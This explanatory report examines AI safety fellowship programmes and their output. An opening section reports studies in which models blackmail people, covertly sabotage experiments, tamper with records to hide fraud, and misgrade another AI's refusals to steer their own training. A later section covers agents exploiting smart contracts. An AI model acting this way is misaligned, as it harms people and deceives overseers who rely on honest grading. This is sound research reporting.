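Newer Claude models do much better on the original test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's worse results to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which used ordinary chats where the model had no tools and could not take actions. The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

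Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only cut the rate from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient remedy was a set of conversations in which an AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. It worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size.

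A good score on the old test can be misleading. After training on scenarios like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of almost zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in 14 more recent models. Lynch did the work as an Anthropic fellow. The team used Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic also lists among its fellows' output. An AI auditor runs a simulated job for the model under test, and the researchers then read the transcript. They found four kinds of failure, including agents that coached people to disclose confidential information. They reported detailed rates for the other three:

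- **Covert sabotage.** Each agent worked at a fictional AI company on an experiment it was likely to find objectionable. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. Ten other models never did so secretly, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.
- **Helping with fraud.** A company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.
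- **Dishonest grading.** Each model had to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with surveillance or with causing distress to AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly graded the refusal as compliance in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts, compared with 11.1 per cent for GPT-5.5.

The grading experiment gives the best evidence about motive. The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed one sentence about how Anthropic would use the grades. In the first version, an honest grade would train future models not to refuse. In the second, an honest grade would not do this, and a false one would discourage obedience. With the second version, Mythos Preview's error rate dropped to 16.7 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8's dropped from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The models were changing their answers to influence training. This matters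 because labs now rely on models to grade training data and monitor other models.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They tested some models more than others while adjusting the scenarios, and 20 runs is a small sample. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent, based on the researchers' method for calculating 95 per cent confidence intervals. All the grading transcripts also showed a Claude model refusing for reasons that other Claude models may share, which could explain part of the gap with GPT-5.5.

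Newer models have mostly not blackmailed people in the old scenario, at least in the results Anthropic has reported for Claude, but they still act against instructions in other ways.

### Tools for tracing a model's internal steps

The third project made an existing interpretability method publicly available. Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote a software library called circuit-tracer, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had helped develop the method at Anthropic. Decode Research, which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia, built an online version for people who don't write code.

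A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated ideas. The method uses transcoders, extra networks that imitate parts of the model but break its activity into "features", many of which match a single recognisable idea. For a given prompt, the software calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and the model's next word. It then draws these effects as an attribution graph, which the researcher simplifies by removing the weakest links and grouping similar features.

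Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) show in *circuit-tracer* how this works on Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google. They asked it to complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a group of features for Texas, which suggested that the model first identified the state and then its capital.

To check this, they suppressed the Texas features and strengthened a group for California. The probability the model assigned to Austin fell from 44 per cent to 9 per cent, and Sacramento became its top answer at 30 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that the features affect the answer.

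The library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. The smallest models run on a free online service, so a student without a research budget can use the library. The graphs show what happens given the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter, but not how that mechanism selected those words. Some of the model's activity also ends up in "error" nodes that nobody can interpret. Each graph explains only one prompt, so researchers still have to work out whether the same steps occur on other prompts.

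Other researchers have built on the library. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that handles images as well as text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls circuit-tracer the open-source reference implementation and cites later work by Hanna and Ameisen on whether models plan rhymes in advance. Hanna was still adding features in 2026, according to Neuronpedia.

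Labelling a graph by hand can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes using a language model instead, at a cost of about five cents for a small graph. The language model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The team then had it label 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, more than a researcher could label by hand in a four-month fellowship. Another model picked the ten most promising, and two of those proved interesting. The labels were too coarse for arithmetic, and the team tested only one small model.

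### Smart-contract exploits

Through both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian led a project with colleagues to estimate, in dollars, how much damage AI agents could do by hacking smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically. Smart contracts made the estimate possible because their code is usually public and a flaw can let a thief take the money directly.

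Fellows built a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find the flaw in each contract and write a working attack. The tests ran on simulated copies of blockchains. Together, ten models successfully attacked 207 of the contracts, and the simulated thefts totaled $550.1 million.

That total may overstate the models' ability, because they could have read about the older attacks during training. The researchers looked separately at 34 attacks that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of these, for a total of $4.6 million. Anthropic quotes this figure to applicants, but two contracts account for 92 per cent of it.

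The benchmark also contains only contracts with known flaws, whereas a thief would have to find vulnerable contracts. In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

The profit is tiny and doesn't account for the researchers' time, but the two flaws were real. Four days after an agent found one of them, an attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000. An anonymous security researcher rescued the money that the other flaw put at risk. The cost of an attack should also fall as models improve. Over four generations of Claude models, the typical number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 per cent.

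The project was also useful to defenders, because developers can use the same agents to check a contract before releasing it. The team made the benchmark public and argued that criminals already had enough reason to build such tools. The models in the study are now about a year old, so a current estimate would require running the benchmark on newer ones.

### Which projects needed a lab?

None of the four original projects seems to have needed a lab's secret data or a closed model's weights. The table lists which models the fellows used and what they could build on.

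| Project | Models | Starting point | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal learning | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, and open-weight Qwen | Public methods for training one model on another's output | Yes, and several groups have |
| Agentic misalignment | 16 models from Anthropic and its competitors | Anthropic's blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 | Mostly, while the companies still offer those models |
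| Circuit tracing | Open-weight Gemma, Llama and Qwen | A method the mentors had already published | Yes |
| Smart contracts | 10 models, including Claude and GPT-5 | A public catalogue of past attacks | Yes, with enough API credits |

Circuit-tracer benefited most from its mentors' knowledge. Ameisen and Lindsey had published the method, so anyone could have tried to write the same software, but the fellows could ask the method's inventors why a graph looked wrong or which details mattered. That probably saved them weeks.

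The agentic misalignment study also grew out of work at Anthropic, which had already seen Claude Opus 4 resort to blackmail. The 2026 follow-up may have needed more access than the public has, since it includes a preview model, Claude Mythos Preview, and quotes at length from Claude models' reasoning.

The smart-contract research needed money more than access. Searching 2,849 contracts with GPT-5 cost less than a quarter of one month's compute budget, but more than three times OpenAI's largest grant of API credits for outside researchers.

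Internal access mattered most after the fellows had finished. They could show without it that Claude would blackmail people, but only Anthropic could find and change the part of Claude's training that was responsible.

### How many fellows publish?

In January 2026, Anthropic told applicants that over 80 per cent of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. By the autumn, it told them that over 65 per cent of more than 200 fellows had published work from their fellowship. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily show a decline.

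Rumage attributes the first rate to the initial cohort alone, for which Anthropic had planned 10 to 15 places. In a group of that size, one extra paper can change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Those fellows also had six months for their research, compared with four for later fellows.

The second figure probably includes fellows who had not had time to publish. When Anthropic was recruiting for January 2027, the July cohort was still working and another was due to start in late September or October. If 40 of the 200 fellows were still researching or writing up, and 130 of the other 160 had published, the rate among those who had finished would be 81 per cent, about the same as before. Anthropic has not said how many recent fellows its total includes, so the real rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

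The second figure may also include fellows in the reinforcement-learning and systems tracks that Anthropic added later. A fellow who finds a way to make training faster may have less freedom to publish it, because competitors could use it. Without separate figures for each track, outsiders can't tell whether safety fellows publish more often than the others.

The wording also changed. "Produced papers" could include drafts that no journal or conference had accepted, while "published work" excludes private drafts but could include blog posts or software. Anthropic's examples of published work include the tool Petri, and the smart-contract study appeared on Anthropic's website. Applicants can't tell from either phrase how many papers passed peer review.

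The rates also count people rather than papers. Two fellows wrote circuit-tracer together, so one paper added two people to the total. More than 130 fellows have published, but they may have produced far fewer than 130 papers.

These rates are hard to compare with those of MATS and Astra because equivalent figures for the two nonprofits are not easy to find. Overlap between the programmes would also complicate a comparison. MATS hosted the smart-contract study's two lead authors, so MATS and Anthropic could each count it as a success. The length of a placement would matter too, since MATS fellows with an extension have much longer to finish a paper.

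OpenAI's first results will require the same care. Counting only papers would understate its fellows' output, because OpenAI also accepts datasets and benchmarks. Comparing their output in February 2027 with that of Anthropic fellows who finished in 2025 would also be unfair, because the Anthropic fellows will have had more than a year to publish.

### Would the research have happened anyway?

Even if every fellow published, that would not show how much research a fellowship caused. Anthropic can choose from thousands of applicants, including experienced researchers, and many of those it accepts would probably have published good research at a university, in another fellowship or in a job.

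Some of the projects would probably have happened without the fellows. While Hanna and Piotrowski were working on circuit-tracer, another group released its own open-source version of the same method. The smart-contract team cites two similar efforts to exploit contracts with language models. Anthropic was also completing projects with outside collaborators before the programme began. The fellowship may still have made this work faster or better.

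Subliminal learning may be the finding most likely to have come much later without the programme. The result was surprising, and the later papers trace the idea back to the original paper. But no one can know how long someone else would have taken to notice the effect.

A lab could measure its own influence by choosing some fellows at random. It would select finalists it considered equally good, draw lots for the places, and follow everyone for two years. Because only luck would separate the finalists who got places from those who didn't, a large difference in their later work would probably be due to the fellowship.

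One cohort would be too small for this comparison. Suppose 32 finalists won places and 32 did not, and 65 per cent of the first group later published, compared with 45 per cent of the second. The 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 24 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 14 points, and the same difference would be convincing. Anthropic now has enough fellows to reach that number within a few cohorts.

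Many of the unlucky finalists would go on to MATS, Astra or the other lab, so the experiment would compare a fellowship with the next best option open to strong candidates. A funder, or an applicant with several offers, needs to make the same comparison.

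## Do the programmes build independent research or recruit for the labs?

Anthropic's programme does both. Its fellows have published research that other people can check, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. OpenAI has not said whether it hopes to hire its fellows.

### Where fellows go afterwards

Anthropic says that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts joined it full time to work on AI safety. If about 160 people had finished by the autumn of 2026, that would be at least 56 hires. Anthropic's earlier figure was over 40 per cent, but it covered only the first cohort of 10 to 15 people and could mean only five to seven hires, so the apparent decline means little. The total number of hires could be higher, because a fellow who joined Anthropic to make models more capable would not count as a safety hire.

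According to Anthropic's job posting, 25 to 50 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers. Offers, hires and safety jobs elsewhere are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical cohort of ten, the lab makes five offers. Four fellows accept and the fifth joins METR instead. Three fellows without an offer find safety jobs at other organisations, and two return to their old careers. The lab could truthfully report 50 per cent (offers), 40 per cent (hires) or 80 per cent (safety jobs of any kind).

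The published figures for the main programmes count different things in this way.

| Programme | Figure | Who it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 25 to 50 per cent | Earlier cohorts | Full-time offers from Anthropic |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35 per cent | Past cohorts | Full-time safety jobs at Anthropic |
| Astra | Over 80 per cent | First cohort only | Full-time safety jobs anywhere, including at labs |
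| MATS | 80 per cent | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Work in AI safety or security anywhere |
| MATS | 10 per cent | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Co-founding an AI safety start-up that is still active |
| OpenAI | None yet | | |

Anthropic's 35 per cent is therefore not a worse result than Astra's 80 per cent. Most fellows who get an offer from Anthropic also seem to accept it. If at most half received offers and over 35 per cent joined, at least 70 per cent of those with offers accepted, assuming that both figures cover the same cohorts and that nobody joined later through an ordinary application.

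Constellation openly uses Astra for recruitment. It tells applicants that "many fellows are expected to join organizations that are participating in Astra", and it employs people to help fellows find jobs. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, who posted the 2026 call for applications there, wrote that Astra was especially proud of being "a pipeline for full time work in AI safety". Former fellow Michael Chen went straight to METR's policy team, and Aryan Bhatt, another former fellow, now runs a team at Redwood Research and mentors Astra fellows. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean used the fellowship to start work on the scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

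None of those four went to a frontier lab, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all on Constellation's list of employers. Constellation does not say how many fellows each hired, so the labs could have taken a few of them or most.

The figures from MATS have the same gap. Its alumni co-founded Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that now assess OpenAI from the inside, but at least two early alumni went to Anthropic to work on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge and abilities.

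MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 about where they worked and how the programme had helped them. Only 123 people answered, out of more than 450 who had taken part by 2026. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the responses, warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. An employment rate based on the survey would probably be too high.

OpenAI does not mention jobs for fellows in its announcement. Given how much labs pay for good researchers, OpenAI will probably hire some of its fellows. The first real evidence will be where they work after 5 February 2027.

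### The New Yorker article and OpenAI's own safety staff

OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media on 6 April 2026, hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team and a group that studied readiness for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. They also found that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings.

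The reporters had asked to speak to OpenAI researchers who work on existential safety, which concerns disasters that could kill everyone or permanently end human control. A company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." Farrow pointed to the timing of the fellowship announcement.

The article relied partly on private documents. According to Tech Brew, these included memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei, one of the main sources, now runs Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI.

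Two news reports support the claim about computing power. The New Yorker reported that the Superalignment team received 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, after OpenAI had pledged 20 per cent. Fortune had reported in 2024 that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets.

The criticism is weaker where The Next Web cites a third closure, that of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and calls the team Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the original report, describes a group of seven people who promoted OpenAI's mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI moved all seven to other teams. Going by that description, the company probably lost little alignment research when it closed the group.

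No public evidence settles whether OpenAI timed the fellowship's launch to distract from the *New Yorker* article. The programme was planned before that day, since OpenAI had already arranged mentors, an application form and desks at Constellation. But the reporters had approached the company before publication, so it could have chosen the launch date with the article in mind. OpenAI also released policy proposals on job losses that Monday, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

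The Next Web also raised the more important question of whether outside fellows can replace safety researchers inside the company. They can't replace all of those researchers, because the fellowship depends on the company's staff to mentor fellows. They also can't do much of the same work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It adds that responsible development requires safety work closely tied to building the models. Fellows without internal access are poorly placed to do such work.

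OpenAI argues for outside research on the grounds that independent teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. This is a good argument for the $7.5 million grant OpenAI was announcing at the time for the Alignment Project, but a weaker one for the fellowship, because there OpenAI asks for empirical work and supplies the mentors.

The fellowship is also small. If OpenAI took 16 to 32 fellows, as its list of mentors suggests, and each used the full compute budget, stipends and compute would cost between $2.4 million and $4.9 million. That is less than the Alignment Project grant, and it would do little to replace a team like Superalignment.

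Fellows have little say in what the company does with their results. Waters (2026) notes in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* that people in such programmes typically have no direct authority over product releases, and that OpenAI did not explain how their findings would affect its decisions. Suppose a fellow discovers that a GPT model starts to ignore safety instructions after several hours of work. A researcher employed by OpenAI could argue for delaying the next release, while the fellow can tell a mentor and write a paper, which may appear after the release.

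The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the specific claims in The New Yorker's article. Tech Brew reports that Altman, interviewed for the article, said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Days after publication, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. According to NonZero Newsletter, Altman then called the article "incendiary" in a blog post and wondered whether the attack showed the power of words. That complaint concerns the article's possible effects, not the facts about OpenAI's safety teams.

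### Can fellows ask unwelcome questions?

A lab that pays fellows, supervises them and suggests their projects could keep them away from questions it doesn't want answered. Its mentors could do this without forbidding anything, by never proposing projects on those questions. A fellow who wants a job at the lab also has a reason not to push for such projects.

The best evidence against the concern that Anthropic wants to suppress bad news about its models is the research its fellows have published. Their study of agentic misalignment showed Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, and Anthropic uses the study to attract applicants.

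However, Anthropic had already seen the blackmail in its own tests, so the fellows did not reveal a secret. They also found similar behaviour in competitors' models, which made the results less damaging to Anthropic. Evidence that AI can be dangerous also fits Anthropic's public message that the technology needs careful developers.

Questions about the company's own conduct would be a harder test. A fellow might ask whether Anthropic should have delayed a release, whether it monitors its own staff's use of AI closely enough, or whether it has kept its safety commitments. None of the projects Anthropic describes to applicants addresses questions like these. Some would be hard to answer without internal records, which is one reason the labs now admit embedded assessors. But a fellow could use public documents alone to study whether a company had kept its commitments.

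Steering is hard to detect from published papers, because the evidence would be in the projects nobody proposed. Garg's LessWrong post of 2 December 2026, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, suggests a way to look for it. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from MATS and three other nonprofit programmes, then labelled each with its research themes. Comparing the results with a list of projects pitched by lab mentors would show which subjects the labs leave out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish such a list for its fellowship.

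Whoever was right about the October dismissals at OpenAI, they give fellows there another good reason to check the rules before showing outsiders a finding that might embarrass the company.

### Do the labs take talent from everyone else?

Universities and nonprofits cannot easily match the labs' pay. OpenAI's $3,850 a week is about $200,000 a year, roughly three times what a postdoctoral researcher at an American university might earn. If the best newcomers go to the labs and stay, fewer people will do research the labs do not want or check the labs' claims.

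The labs can reply that they train people for the whole field. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work full time on safety at other organisations. This could mean that more fellows went elsewhere than joined Anthropic, or only that some went elsewhere. Anthropic also designed the programme mainly for people who were not yet safety researchers, and recruiting someone who writes banking software doesn't take a researcher away from universities or nonprofits.

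Both sides could be right. Suppose that, of 100 fellows, 40 would otherwise have taken safety jobs at universities and nonprofits, and 60 would have stayed out of the field. After the fellowship, 35 join the lab, 35 take safety jobs at universities and nonprofits, and 30 leave the field. The field gains 30 people, but universities and nonprofits lose five. If only 20 of the 100 would otherwise have taken those jobs, universities and nonprofits would gain 15. The effect depends on what fellows would have done otherwise as well as where they go, and Anthropic has not published enough about either to calculate it.

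The Anthropic Residency is more likely to take people from universities, because Anthropic aims it partly at professors. A professor who leaves permanently also stops supervising doctoral students. One who returns after six weeks may instead help the university by bringing back new questions and contacts.

### Five tests of independence

OpenAI says its fellowship supports "independent" research. The table compares the fellowship with the other main programmes on five questions relevant to whether that description is accurate.

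| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic Fellows | MATS | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fellow? | OpenAI | Anthropic | A separate nonprofit, under the 2025 terms | Constellation does not name the funder |
| Who picks the topic? | Not stated | Fellows, from mentors' proposals | Usually mentors, though fellows could propose their own in 2025 | Fellows and mentors, after the host organisation pitches projects |
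| Who approves publication? | Not public | Not public, though fellows aim for public results | Not public | Not public |
| Who owns the work? | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| May fellows criticise the organisation? | Not public | Not public, but fellows have published bad results about Claude | Not public | Not public |

Pay separates the lab-run programmes from the nonprofits most clearly. In 2025, according to MATS, its fellows' stipends came from a separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support. But fellows who wanted an extension had to find outside funding and get an endorsement from MATS's managers, who usually deferred to the mentor. Fellows with a mentor at OpenAI or Google DeepMind therefore usually needed that lab employee's support to continue. MATS now offers a stipend for extensions itself, which should make fellows less dependent on outside funders.

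The nonprofits have powerful funders too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research and has funded both MATS and Constellation. It also employs 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors that Constellation lists for Astra. A fellow who disagreed with its priorities might hesitate to say so. The conflict of interest is milder than at a lab, though, because Coefficient Giving does not sell the AI models that fellows study.

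Fellows choose topics in much the same way at Anthropic and in Astra's empirical stream. At Astra, according to Constellation, host organisations pitch projects and fellows settle on one with their mentors. Apart from the three lab employees, Astra's empirical mentors are five people from Redwood Research, two from Truthful AI and one from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They have their own research agendas, but their employers, unlike Anthropic, do not make frontier models.

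MATS gives fellows more freedom in principle. Its 2025 rules let applicants propose their own research, although those who did faced tougher selection than those who applied to a mentor. In practice, a fellow's independence depends heavily on the mentor. Most fellows in the OpenAI stream work on a topic that comes from OpenAI, though their pay comes from elsewhere.

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project can support work that is more independent than its fellowship's. OpenAI says the grant does not influence how the UK AI Security Institute selects projects. Recipients can therefore pursue questions that no OpenAI mentor would have chosen.

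Permission to publish may matter most, but none of the four programmes appears to have made its rules on this public. Both labs expect fellows to produce research, but OpenAI does not promise in its announcement that they may publish it. OpenAI has assured its embedded assessors that it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It could easily give its fellows the same assurance, since they see no internal systems.

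**Ownership** is just as unclear. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in work its employees do as part of their jobs, while people who are not employees normally own the copyright in their work. Anthropic said it would not officially employ its first fellows, so they probably owned what they wrote unless they signed a contract giving up those rights. Their mentors are employees, so Anthropic may own part of any paper or program that mentors and fellows wrote together. Ownership of code and data matters particularly to a fellow who wants to continue the project at a university or start a company.

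**Freedom to criticise** a lab can depend on unpublished contract terms. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Anthropic had also used such promises in some severance agreements, and said that summer that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Nobody has reported a similar clause in either company's fellowship contracts. Published research on Claude shows that Anthropic's fellows can criticise its models, but not whether they may criticise its management.

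Applicants can settle most of this by asking to see the contract before they resign from a job. They should check:

- whether the lab must approve a paper, how long it can take, and on what grounds it can refuse
- who owns the code and data, and whether the fellow can keep using them afterwards
- how long any duty of confidentiality lasts, and whether it covers conversations with mentors
- whether the fellow may criticise the company in public, both during the programme and after it ends
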